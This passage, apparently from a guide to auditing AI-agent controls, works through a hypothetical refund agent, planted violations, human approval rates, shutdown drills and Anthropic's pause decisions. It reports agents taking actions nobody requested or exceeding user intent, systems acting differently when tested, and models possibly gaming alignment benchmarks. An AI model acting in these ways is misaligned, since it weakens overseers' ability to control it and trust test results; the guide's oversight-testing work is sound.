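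The examiner also has to choose the cases at random, ideally from the whole period. Fifty-nine refunds from one quiet Tuesday are evidence only about that day. If the retailer switched the agent to a new model on March 15, and the control depends on the model, the examiner needs one sample from before the switch and another from after it.

### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose one decision in 10,000 sends a refund to a bank account that doesn't belong to the customer. That is 20 misdirected refunds a month, which could be serious if thieves have learned how to cause them. A random sample of 300 decisions has about a 3 percent chance of including at least one. For a 95 percent chance, the examiner would have to read almost 30,000.

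It's better to look where such failures are likely. The examiner could check every refund above $1,000, every refund to a bank account that the customer added that week, and everything the agent paid while the approval service was down. Auditors do something similar under the PCAOB standard when they test amounts in the accounts. They individually examine any item for which the risk of relying on a sample isn't justified, and they don't count those items as part of the sample.

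The results need to stay separate for the same reason. If the examiner finds 4 failures in 80 suspicious refunds, the overall failure rate is probably much lower than 5 percent. And 300 clean cases from ordinary business are weak evidence that the control works for refunds to new bank accounts, because the sample may include only two or three of those.

But some grave failures haven't happened yet, so there's nothing in the records to target. The examiner then has to create the situation.

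### Planting 40 violations

Suppose the retailer fixes the gaps that the reconciliation found. It routes lost-parcel refunds and the marketing department's agent through the approval step, closes the pilot account, and applies the $200 limit to each order's total refunds over 30 days. The examiner then plants 40 refunds that the payment service should hold. The service holds 34, or 85 percent.

Luck could account for part of this result. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions in small samples, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 71 to 93 percent. The test is therefore good evidence that the control stops more than half of all violations but fewer than 99 percent. It can't distinguish a true rate of 75 percent from one of 90 percent.

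The interval also depends on the 40 cases resembling a random draw from the violations the retailer will face, and they don't, because the examiner made them up. The examiner used ten each of ordinary $240 requests by chat, lost parcels, goodwill payments and split refunds. The control missed six cases, all of them split refunds. If half of the 40 had been split refunds, the same control would have stopped about 28, or 70 percent.

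Examining the six misses is more useful than refining the percentage. Suppose both payments fell on the same day in the four split refunds the service held, but were several days apart in the six it missed. The service is then evidently adding up refunds by day instead of over 30 days. It will miss every refund split across several days until somebody corrects it, so the 85 percent figure isn't a useful measure of its reliability.

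Software that compares an amount with a fixed limit will treat ten identical requests the same way, so nine of them add little. The examiner learns more by varying the amount, the currency, the account or the time of day. Repeats are more informative when an AI model makes the decision, because the same request can get different answers. Even then, by the formula for clean samples, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

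The examiner should also plant some legitimate requests. A payment service that held every refund would score 40 out of 40 on the planted violations, but the retailer would soon have to switch it off.

### Running the test safely

Because a planted violation looks a lot like fraud without written permission, the examiner needs that permission from someone with authority over the payment system, preferably outside the team that runs the agent. It should state what she may do, on which dates and up to what total, and name who can stop the test.

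Each case has to be harmless even if the control fails. At the retailer, the refunds can go to accounts the company owns, capped at perhaps $15,000 in total. Somebody should reverse the payments the same day and remove them from the sales and fraud figures.

An agent may also do something nobody asked for, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its cybersecurity testing. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI responded by pausing its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightening the agents' internet access, monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidering how it designed them. A refund test is much less risky, but the examiner should still find out what else the agent can reach before giving it a case designed to go wrong.

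The people who operate the control shouldn't know when the test will happen, or they may watch the system more closely than usual that week. A few others have to know. If the head of fraud prevention isn't one of them, her staff may spend two days investigating an invented customer, or call the police. (Planted requests for human reviewers need further care, because the test is then of a person's work.)

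A few months later, the examiner should repeat the test with different cases. The retailer will probably have fixed the exact pattern in the results, so the second round might use three payments instead of two, or spread them over a weekend. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should similarly vary the timing and extent of their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them.

### A gas-powered alarm clock

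The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, ran a test of this kind on Energy Star, the federal label for energy-efficient products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy ran the program together. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 products that didn't exist.

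Energy Star certified 15 of the 20 products, rejected 2, and had not responded on the other 3 when the investigation ended. One of the certified products was a gasoline-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. It went through an automated system that triggered human review only when the figures looked unusual, and EPA officials agreed that probably nobody had read the description. Another was a room air cleaner whose photograph on the manufacturer's website showed a space heater with a feather duster attached.

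All 20 products met the program's requirements on paper, so GAO was testing whether anyone would verify the claims. Energy Star required independent verification for only 4 of the 20. It rejected a ventilating fan because officials contacted the testing organization GAO had named and learned that it had never tested the fan. It rejected a light bulb for a similar reason. The investigators left a required safety file number blank for the air cleaner. Officials asked whether the product met the standard, and approved it after the fake company said yes by email.

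The difference between the fan and the air cleaner matches the PCAOB's ranking. Officials asked the applicant about the air cleaner and an independent source about the fan, and only asking the independent source was useful. An examiner could easily repeat the air cleaner mistake with an agent by emailing the engineering team to ask whether a limit is in place.

GAO chose the products partly for their tax benefits and for the controls that might stop them, so 15 out of 20 isn't an estimate of how many false claims would get through in general. It also didn't test the checks that took place after products reached the market. Officials pointed to these checks in their defense, and GAO replied that by then people could already have bought the product. (Private firms did contact two of the fake companies wanting to place orders, which is a reason to plan in advance for removing planted cases.)

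In *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, Wendt reports that the program later revamped its standards and certification. GAO's test may not have been the only cause, since an EPA plan from December 2009, three months before GAO's report, already called for independent testing of most kinds of product before certification. But the test let GAO tell officials exactly which kind of check had worked and which hadn't, which is hard to learn from reading a program's rules.

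### Clean in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case of a control that worked only during tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software in about 590,000 cars sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. The software detected when a car was being tested and turned the full emissions controls on only then. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

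Volkswagen's laboratory emissions measurements were accurate, but the test followed a standard driving pattern that software could recognize, so the results did not hold for cars on the road. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, reports that, according to the EPA, Volkswagen had admitted installing the software. In 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

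A week after accusing the company, the EPA told all manufacturers in a letter that it might also test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use (EPA, 2015). An official named Grundler told reporters, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," according to Good Morning America. The agency kept the standard tests, which are still useful for comparing cars because every car takes the same ones.

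An announced test of an agent control can mislead even if nobody cheats. The retailer's engineers might clear the backlog and restart a stuck service the day before the examiner arrives. Or they might offer a test copy of the system that somebody set up from the policy document, so its approval step covers every kind of refund. The results would be accurate for that copy but not for the live system, which still has the old settings.

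AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in recent models. An examiner therefore has even less reason to assume that an agent behaves in an obvious test as it usually does.

Tests should resemble ordinary work as closely as safety allows. A planted refund could be a copy of a real one from last month with one detail changed, and it should arrive at a normal hour through the channel customers use. A request from "Test Customer 7" for $200.01 is easy to track, but anyone who sees it will recognize it as a test.

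The examiner should then check the result against production records, which include refunds she didn't plant. Suppose the payment service holds all ten planted lost-parcel refunds in a week in June, but the processor's list for the rest of June includes 12 large lost-parcel refunds without an approval. The control evidently works in some circumstances. The examiner should report the 12 bypasses and find out how those refunds differed from the ones she planted. They may all have come from one warehouse whose parcels go through an older system, or all gone out in the weeks before her test.

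## Testing human approval and the power to stop an agent

Once the payment service holds a large refund, a person has to decide whether to pay it. In our hypothetical retailer's invented figures for March, two reviewers refused 590 of 10,000 requests and approved the rest, about 94 percent. Excellent and terrible reviewers could both produce that approval rate. If 1 percent of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of all requests, but so does someone who refuses every hundredth request without reading any.

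### Can the reviewers tell good requests from bad?

An examiner needs to know how much likelier the reviewers are to refuse a bad request than a good one:

discrimination = share of bad requests refused − share of good requests refused

A perfect reviewer scores 1. A rubber stamp, who approves everything, scores 0. Someone who refuses everything also scores 0, as does someone who refuses requests at random. (Statisticians call this measure Youden's index, and medical researchers use it to judge diagnostic tests.)

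To estimate the first share, the examiner plants 40 bad requests throughout a month of the reviewers' ordinary work. Each contains something a careful reviewer could spot. For example, a customer claims that a coat never arrived, but the courier's record on the same screen has the customer's signature. For the second share, an experienced reviewer from another team rechecks ordinary requests, without seeing the original decisions, until she has found 500 legitimate ones.

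Suppose the reviewers refused 12 of the 40 bad requests, or 30 percent, and 10 of the 500 good ones, or 2 percent. Their score is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. They do better than a rubber stamp but miss most of the bad requests. Because the sample of bad requests is small, the 95 percent interval for the share refused is wide, about 18 to 45 percent by Wilson's method.

The examiner can combine these results with March's refusals to estimate how many bad requests got through. If *b* is the share of requests that are bad, then

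0.30*b* + 0.02(1 − *b*) = 0.059, so *b* = 0.039/0.28, or about 14 percent

That would mean about 1,390 bad requests in March, of which the reviewers refused about 420 and paid about 970. (The interval for the number paid runs from about 500 to about 2,000.) Either the retailer has a serious fraud problem or the planted requests were harder to spot than real bad ones. To find out which, the experienced reviewer could read 100 of March's approvals. If the estimate is right, about ten should be bad.

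Reporting both shares as well as the difference is useful because the two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. A reviewer who refuses 60 percent of bad requests and 32 percent of good ones also scores 0.28, but would anger many honest customers.

Since this is a test of people, the company should tell the reviewers that test cases will appear from time to time, without saying when. It should report results for the team as a whole and keep them out of performance reviews. A reviewer who is afraid of failing might refuse anything slightly unusual to protect herself, which would change the behavior the examiner is trying to measure.

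### How long a decision takes

The retailer's two reviewers would have around 100 seconds per request if they did nothing else all month. If meetings, training and phone calls left each of them 120 hours for reviewing, they would have 240 hours between them, which allows at most 86 seconds for each of 10,000 requests.

The examiner should also time a few experienced people on 30 ordinary requests, with no queue waiting, to check whether a careful review takes six minutes. If it does, the retailer's reviewers have time to judge 2,400 requests a month properly, or 24 percent of the total.

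This doesn't prove that the approval step fails, because good reviewers might spend ten seconds on an obvious request and ten minutes on an odd one. Suppose the log shows that reviewers usually take five minutes to refuse a request and eight seconds to approve one. They may be sorting requests sensibly at a glance, but if they also approved most of the planted bad requests in eight seconds, a glance isn't enough to catch bad requests. Logged times can also overstate the attention a request received, since a reviewer may open it and then step away.

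The American health insurer Cigna is the best-known case of people approving decisions too fast to have reviewed them. In many states, an insurer's doctor must review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica reported from internal documents and interviews that a Cigna algorithm flagged tests and procedures that didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and that doctors then signed the rejections in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

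The totals alone would have given an examiner reason for suspicion. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled, and one doctor had rejected 121,000 in two months. Even if she had worked 160 hours a month and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, but repeatedly declined to give details. According to The Hospitalist, two members of Cigna health plans later sued the company in California, alleging that it had failed to review claims properly.

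A doctor may add little when a test plainly doesn't fit a diagnosis, but then the algorithm's list of acceptable tests is the real control, and an examiner should test the list instead of counting signatures. The list could be wrong. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision on appeal. Cigna paid after an outside reviewer found that the test had been medically necessary. The company expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal such a rejection, so few complaints would have been poor evidence that the rejections were right.

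### Approving an agent's commands all day

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The figure had reached 97 percent by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. People may read plans more carefully than commands, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

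These rates have the same weakness as the retailer's, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran, whatever the tester decided.)

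Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. Refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An examiner should therefore plant some test requests late in a reviewer's shift, because testing only early in the shift may overstate how often reviewers refuse dangerous commands.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so their discrimination score is unknown. If they refused 3 percent, as users in general did, they would score about 0.11 overall and about 0.02 late in a long session, which is almost a rubber stamp. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two groups of people.

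Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and a developer who could wipe out her own company's database might read more carefully. But the test was simple and the command was clearly dangerous. The result is bad enough that a company relying on approvals like these should have to show that its own reviewers do better.

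The automated check, which is an AI model, blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. In earlier testing, it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary ones. That gives a discrimination score of about 0.83. But Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they don't include actions that nobody noticed, which the check may be worse at catching. Anthropic doesn't consider the check a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

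An approval rate also excludes actions that no person was asked to approve. By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. A log of 5,000 careful approvals is weak evidence of human control if the agent took 400,000 actions in the same period.

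People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages.)

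Anthropic interprets this as users changing from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. A user who approves every step can refuse one without interrupting, so interruptions should rise when approvals stop. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. And many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. In a sample of interruptions, users were supplying technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and reacting to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. To find out whether watching works as a control, an examiner would have to plant an action that users should stop and see who stops it.

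### Whether a weak reviewer is better than none

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm even when everyone follows them. He found evidence suggesting that people can't perform the oversight the policies require. He also found that because the policies rely on this oversight anyway, they make flawed algorithms look acceptable, create a false sense of security, and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results.

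Anthropic's experiment supports his first point, at least for repetitive approvals. The obvious objection to his second point is that even a weak reviewer stops some bad actions. The retailer's reviewers caught perhaps 420 bad refunds in March that the retailer would otherwise have paid.

That reply holds only if the retailer would run the same agent without reviewers. If the finance director lets the agent handle large refunds only because a person approves them, then without reviewers the agent might have a hard limit of $200, and the 970 bad refunds wouldn't have gone out through it. So the examiner should ask what the company would let the agent do without an approval step. If the company would allow exactly the same actions, the reviewers reduce risk. If it would allow much less, the company has taken on extra risk by relying on a control that catches 30 percent of bad requests, and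 somebody should decide whether letting the agent do more is worth that risk.

Another reply is that poor oversight may reflect poor conditions, which a company could improve by giving reviewers fewer requests, more time and better information before repeating the test. This is compatible with Green's proposal that an agency justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works, with public review before it adopts the system. The retailer could apply a similar rule internally by requiring a discrimination score of, say, 0.7 before it raises the agent's limit.

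Green was writing about governments, which can decide who gets benefits or goes to jail, and his full remedy would be excessive for coat refunds. Still, his argument is a good reason to test the human before giving a company credit for having a "human in the loop".

### Who can stop the agent

A reviewer can refuse one refund at a time. If the agent starts paying every customer twice, someone has to be able to stop it altogether, and the Justice Department's question about whether compliance staff have enough authority becomes quite practical. An examiner could ask these questions separately of the engineer on call, the head of customer service and the finance director:

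- Who can stop the refund agent right now without asking anyone?
- When did somebody last stop it, and why?
- What did that cost the company?
- Has anyone overruled a decision to stop it, or talked a colleague out of making one?
- Whose pay depends on the agent running?

Disagreement about who would stop the agent is informative. If the engineer thinks only the head of customer service can stop it, and she thinks the engineer would do it, nobody will stop the agent when something goes wrong.

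Suppose they agree that the engineer stopped the agent one Saturday in May after it refunded some orders twice. The stop was supposed to last until Monday, but after six hours the head of customer service ordered the agent back on, although nobody had fixed the fault. About 1,700 refunds were late by then, and she earns a bonus for fast refunds. The engineer officially has the power to stop the agent, but he can keep it off only until the stop starts to cost his colleague money, and he has probably learned not to try again.

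The incident record, the messages sent at the time and the bonus plan are better evidence than anyone's memory. Stops that somebody proposed and then dropped are also useful, because they show who usually wins the argument. A stop is weak evidence of authority if it disrupted nothing, say at 4 a.m. on a holiday, and much stronger evidence if it delayed a product launch.

### Reading the exceptions register

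Companies often weaken a control by making exceptions to it while keeping it in place on paper. A well-run company lists these exceptions in a register. The only exceptions the retailer's policy permits are the finance director's recall waivers of up to 30 days, but its register on September 21 has four entries.

| Request | Decided by | Start | Planned end | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle recall: pay refunds above $200 without approval | Finance director | March 3 | April 2 | Ended March 28 |
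| Summer backlog: raise the limit from $200 to $500 | Head of customer service | July 6 | July 20 | Renewed every two weeks, still open |
| New warehouse: no approval for lost parcels | Finance director | August 10 | "When integration is complete" | Open |
| Customers of ten years' standing: no approval | Finance director | None | None | Refused August 24 |

The kettle entry is what an exception should look like. It had a reason the policy permits, an approver who didn't benefit from it, and an end date that people kept to.

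The backlog entry breaks the policy. It has nothing to do with a recall, and the person who gets a bonus for fast refunds approved it. The exception was supposed to last two weeks but is still open after eleven, so it has become the real rule. If 7,000 of the 10,000 large refunds are for $500 or less, the approval step now covers only the other 3,000, even though the old limit is still in the policy.

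The warehouse entry has the right approver but no review date, only "when integration is complete," which may never happen. The refusal at the bottom is a good sign because it shows that the finance director will turn somebody down, although one refusal is limited evidence.

An examiner should then compare the register with the payment service's settings and the processor's list of payments. If refunds from an outlet store have been going through without approval since April, and the register has no entry for them, somebody made an exception without recording it. An empty register isn't reassuring on its own, because the company may be making exceptions and not recording them.

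A control that has never refused a request also needs an explanation, but it may still constrain behavior. Perhaps no bad requests have arrived, or staff know what the reviewer would refuse and don't ask, in which case the control is working very well. The reviewer may also send doubtful requests back for changes, while the log records only the final approval. An examiner can check for this by looking for requests that people withdrew or amended.

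Whether an absence of correct refusals is meaningful depends on the number of requests. Suppose 1 percent of requests are bad and the reviewer catches 30 percent of those. The chance of no correct refusals in 100 requests is 0.997^100, or about 74 percent, so their absence is almost no evidence either way. In 1,000 requests, the chance falls to about 5 percent, and the company should be able to explain why there were none. In either case, planting bad requests can show whether the reviewer catches them.

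Frequent refusals don't prove much either. Anthropic reports that since mid-May 2026, the automated check has blocked at least one action in about 10 percent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and treats this as evidence that the check works. That may be right, but mistaken blocks alone could produce a similar rate. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, as in Anthropic's earlier test, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one mistaken block. An examiner would need to read some of the blocked actions to know what the check had prevented.

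### A timed shutdown drill

A shutdown procedure may go unused for years, so an examiner usually has to arrange a test. With written permission from someone senior, she picks an ordinary night and messages the on-call engineer that the refund agent is paying customers twice. The message is labeled as a drill, but the engineer gets no advance warning. Extra staff stand by to handle refunds while the agent is off.

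| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00 a.m. | The examiner sends the message |
| 2:11 | The engineer reads it |
| 2:34 | The engineer reaches a manager who can authorize a stop |
| 2:41 | The engineer switches the agent off |
| 2:47 | The last refund already in the queue goes out |

If the agent works evenly through the month, it makes about 4.6 decisions a minute, so it made about 190 between the message and the switch-off. The longest delay was the 23-minute search for permission, which a better switch would not shorten. The company could remove that delay by letting the engineer on call stop the agent first and explain afterward. It also needs to deal with the queue, because payments already in it can still go out after the agent is off.

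The examiner should time the stop until the payment processor shows no further payments from the agent. A status page showing "stopped" isn't enough, since a scheduled program may restart the agent ten minutes later or another agent may pick up its work with the same credentials. The examiner should also check that the company has canceled those credentials and that a person has taken over the unfinished refunds. Somebody then has to restart the agent safely, which can be harder than stopping it.

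It's sensible to repeat the drill when the most experienced engineer is on vacation. If only one person knows how to stop the agent, the company has no working shutdown procedure when that person is away.

A drill measures whether people can stop the agent, but it can't fully measure whether they would, because everybody knows the agent will soon be running again. Evidence of willingness has to come from decisions in which people had to give something up.

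### Anthropic's pause pledge and its six-week delay

AI developers face a larger version of this decision when they consider holding back a new model. Anthropic provided evidence on both sides within one year.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it had dropped the pledge to pause.

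The main reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. When announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't establish that they were dangerous. It also said that government action had been slow and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for the most capable models alone.

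Anthropic also wrote that it could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the intent of the policy. This is a fair point in its favor, because a company that openly withdraws a pledge at least lets outsiders know that it no longer applies. Leaving a pledge in place without expecting to honor it would be policy-practice decoupling. The new policy requires regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. It also requires Anthropic to publish nonbinding safety goals and grade itself on them.

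Critics argue that a promise to stop is useful only if it still applies when stopping is expensive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered safety commitments from AI companies worthless. Anthropic said it was making the change before its models reached the higher levels. That may have been more honest than waiting, but it also means nobody will find out whether the company would have kept the old pledge. Examiners should ask who can change a voluntary rule like this and how much notice they must give.

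On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the early and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. The company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*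 (Lotz, 2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should slow down enough to build powerful AI safely, but that pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

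In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime (Eli Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The project's forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. They expected a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to help improve future ones. They estimated that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

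The six weeks and the 2 to 3 days don't conflict, because they measure different things. Six weeks is how late one training run starts, which may shrink Anthropic's lead. The 2 to 3 days is a model's estimate of how much later the danger arrives. A company can make a real sacrifice for a stop that makes little difference to the risk, much as the retailer's reviewers can work hard and catch few bad refunds. The forecast also leaves out Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay. If six weeks of work kept someone from stealing the weights, the delay would have been worthwhile even if it didn't slow AI progress at all.

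Some critics think the measures are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the 14-day wait. After earlier, temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not only ad hoc decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, acknowledges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says it doesn't always do so.

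In the comments on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader questioned whether the delay changed anything, asking if Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause, and a third pointed to the company's other costly steps. The first reader's question is the right one for an examiner to ask. The best evidence would be the training schedule from before the decision and records of how Anthropic used its computers between November and January.

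The two decisions suggest that Anthropic's leaders can stop a training run and are sometimes willing to, but that no rule obliges them to. In February they gave up a commitment that would have bound them in advance, and in November they delayed a model when nothing required it. The delay is better evidence of willingness than an untested pledge, but that willingness depends on the judgment of the people in charge, who could decide differently next time. January will be a harder test, because if the security work is unfinished by then, Anthropic will have to choose between its higher standard and its new start date. Outsiders will be able to judge that choice only if they know what the standard was.

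## Finding out whether working controls reduce harm

Suppose the retailer has fixed everything the examiner found. The payment service holds every refund above $200, the reviewers catch most of the bad ones, and the engineer on call can stop the agent without asking anyone. The retailer could still lose as much to fraud as before, because fraudsters can file more claims for $190. Testing the approval step again wouldn't reveal this means-ends decoupling, so the examiner has to measure fraud losses.

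### When stricter rules defeat their purpose

Strict enforcement can itself cause this kind of failure, according to Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*. His main examples are voluntary sustainability standards, such as Fairtrade's rules for farmers. He calls such fields "opaque" because outsiders have trouble seeing what people do and working out what effect it has. His argument goes as follows:

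1. In an opaque field, some people break the rules because they don't know how to comply. Others could comply but expect nobody to notice if they don't.
2. Standard-setters respond with detailed rules that are the same for everyone, strong rewards and penalties, and training in "best practices". Compliance rises, partly because inspectors can check uniform rules more easily.
3. But the underlying problem has many interacting causes and differs from place to place. A uniform rule may fix one cause while making another worse, and it stops people from trying solutions that would suit local conditions better.
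4. Stricter enforcement can therefore move everyone further from the goal. Loosening the rules would help honest members but would also make cheating easier.

For example, many sustainability standards ban child labor outright. Wijen quotes critics of Fairtrade who reported that many small farmers thought enforcing the ban could reduce families' income and make their children less likely to go to school. Wijen suggests that in a very poor region it might be better to limit children's hours and tasks and make employers provide schooling. That rule would be harder to enforce, since an inspector can see a child working in a field but not how many hours the child worked last month.

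The paper is theoretical, and Wijen describes the evidence on whether sustainability standards work as inconclusive. He also expects the trade-off to be weaker where results are easier to see, as in sports.

Some of the harms that agent controls are meant to reduce are much easier to measure than others. A retailer can count much of the money it loses to bad refunds, but it is far harder to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it's hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Requiring a minimum score on a fixed benchmark could make this problem worse.

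A rigid rule could also backfire at the retailer. Suppose the company learns how fast its reviewers work and then requires them to spend at least six minutes on every large refund. An examiner could easily check compliance in the log. But reviewers would spend more time than needed on obvious cases and have less left for unusual ones, so they might follow the rule perfectly and still catch fewer bad refunds.

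Wijen recommends considering a rule's side effects before imposing it, selecting and training members so that they share the goal, and combining a few universal rules with versions adapted to local conditions. The retailer could keep the $200 hold everywhere but let each review team decide which claims need the longest review.

### Companies that adapted their programs

*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) found some support for flexibility in a study of four multinationals, of which two were mining companies, one a water utility and one a tobacco company. All four reported similar kinds of outside pressure. From 81 interviews and 70 documents, the researchers identified 13 social and environmental initiatives that a company had clearly carried out and whose results they could assess. Most initiatives at the companies they call SouthMining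 and WaterCo succeeded, while failure was more common at NorthMining and TobaCo.

SouthMining and WaterCo relied heavily on local managers, who learned what was happening in nearby communities and adapted the programs accordingly. NorthMining and TobaCo gathered information centrally and used it to make their practices consistent, with little regard for the effects of those practices. The researchers also cite Dick and Coule, who found that charities were more likely to achieve their aims when they could justify departing from accepted practices that didn't work.

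Without being asked, 12 interviewees at SouthMining and WaterCo said that social responsibility increases profits, while nobody at the other two companies did. Crilly and colleagues similarly found that companies were more likely to carry out their policies when managers saw them as an opportunity.

Four companies are too few to rule out other explanations, and the researchers knew which companies had done well before they looked for reasons. They also judged success by what managers and the intended beneficiaries thought, not by measuring outcomes, and sided with the beneficiaries in the three cases where the two groups disagreed. Managers may also have become confident because their programs were working.

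The study raises a problem for examiners, because outsiders find it harder to evaluate experimentation than consistency. SouthMining's head of central finance admitted that its many local initiatives might not add up to a consistent policy, so an examiner with a checklist might have preferred NorthMining. But if examiners accept every departure from policy as a local adaptation, companies can excuse any departure. A reasonable compromise is to let companies vary a control if they measure how the harm changes.

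### Measuring an effect with a staged rollout

Suppose fraudsters have moved to claims of $200 or less, which the agent pays without a reviewer. The retailer adds a check that compares each small claim for a missing parcel with the courier's delivery record. It starts the check in the north of the country in June and will add the south later. Fraud investigators use the same method in both regions to count wrongful refunds of every kind per 10,000 small-refund decisions. (These numbers are invented too.)

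| Region | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, where the check started in June | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| South, which doesn't have the check yet | 11 | 9 | −2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −4 |

Looking only at the north would suggest that the check prevented 6 wrongful refunds per 10,000. But something also reduced them by 2 in the south, where there was no check. If it did the same in the north, the check accounts for the other 4:

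estimated effect = (6 − 12) − (9 − 11) = −4 per 10,000

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the check, the rate in the north would have changed by as much as the rate in the south, falling from 12 to 10. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so an examiner can't prove the assumption, but there are several ways it can fail:

- The retailer may have started in the north because May was unusually bad there. If the north's usual rate is 9, some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Comparing the two regions over the previous year would help reveal this.
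- Something else may have changed only in the north, such as the courier.
- Fraudsters may have moved south. Suppose 1 of the 9 wrongful refunds per 10,000 in the south came from people whom the check drove out of the north. Without them the south would have fallen to 8, so the true effect in the north is 3, and one of those 3 only moved.
- The investigators may have started looking harder in the north, which would make the check seem less effective than it is.

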